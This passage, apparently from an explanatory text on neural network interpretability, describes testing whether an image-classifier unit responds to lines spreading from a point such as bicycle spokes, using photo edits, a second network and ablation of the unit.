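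The preference for spreading lines appears in both networks, but some details of the synthesized image seem specific to the first. Testing the second network is like repeating an experiment in a second mouse. The result matters for a claim about what networks of this design learn, but failing to find the preference in the second network would not refute a claim about the original unit.

#### Intervention

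So far the evidence shows only that spreading lines and high activation tend to occur together. The researcher therefore edits two sets of 50 photographs and measures the original unit's average activation.

| Photographs | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | Fill the gaps between the spokes | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Bicycles | Remove the tyre and rim but keep the spokes | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Bicycles | Paint over an equal area elsewhere | 7.8 | 7.6 |
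| Plain walls | Add lines that spread from a point | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Plain walls | Add parallel lines of the same length and contrast | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The unit's response depends on the spokes but not on the rest of the wheel. Painting over another part of the picture has little effect, so the drop in the first row isn't a general reaction to edited photographs. Spreading lines on walls can also excite the unit, with no wheel in the picture.

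Finally, the researcher sets the unit's activation to zero and runs the classifier on new photographs. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points for bicycles and 5 for umbrellas, but by less than 1 point when the researcher does the same to randomly chosen units in the layer. If accuracy had not changed, the rule would still describe what excites the unit, but there would be no evidence that the network relies on it to recognize bicycles.
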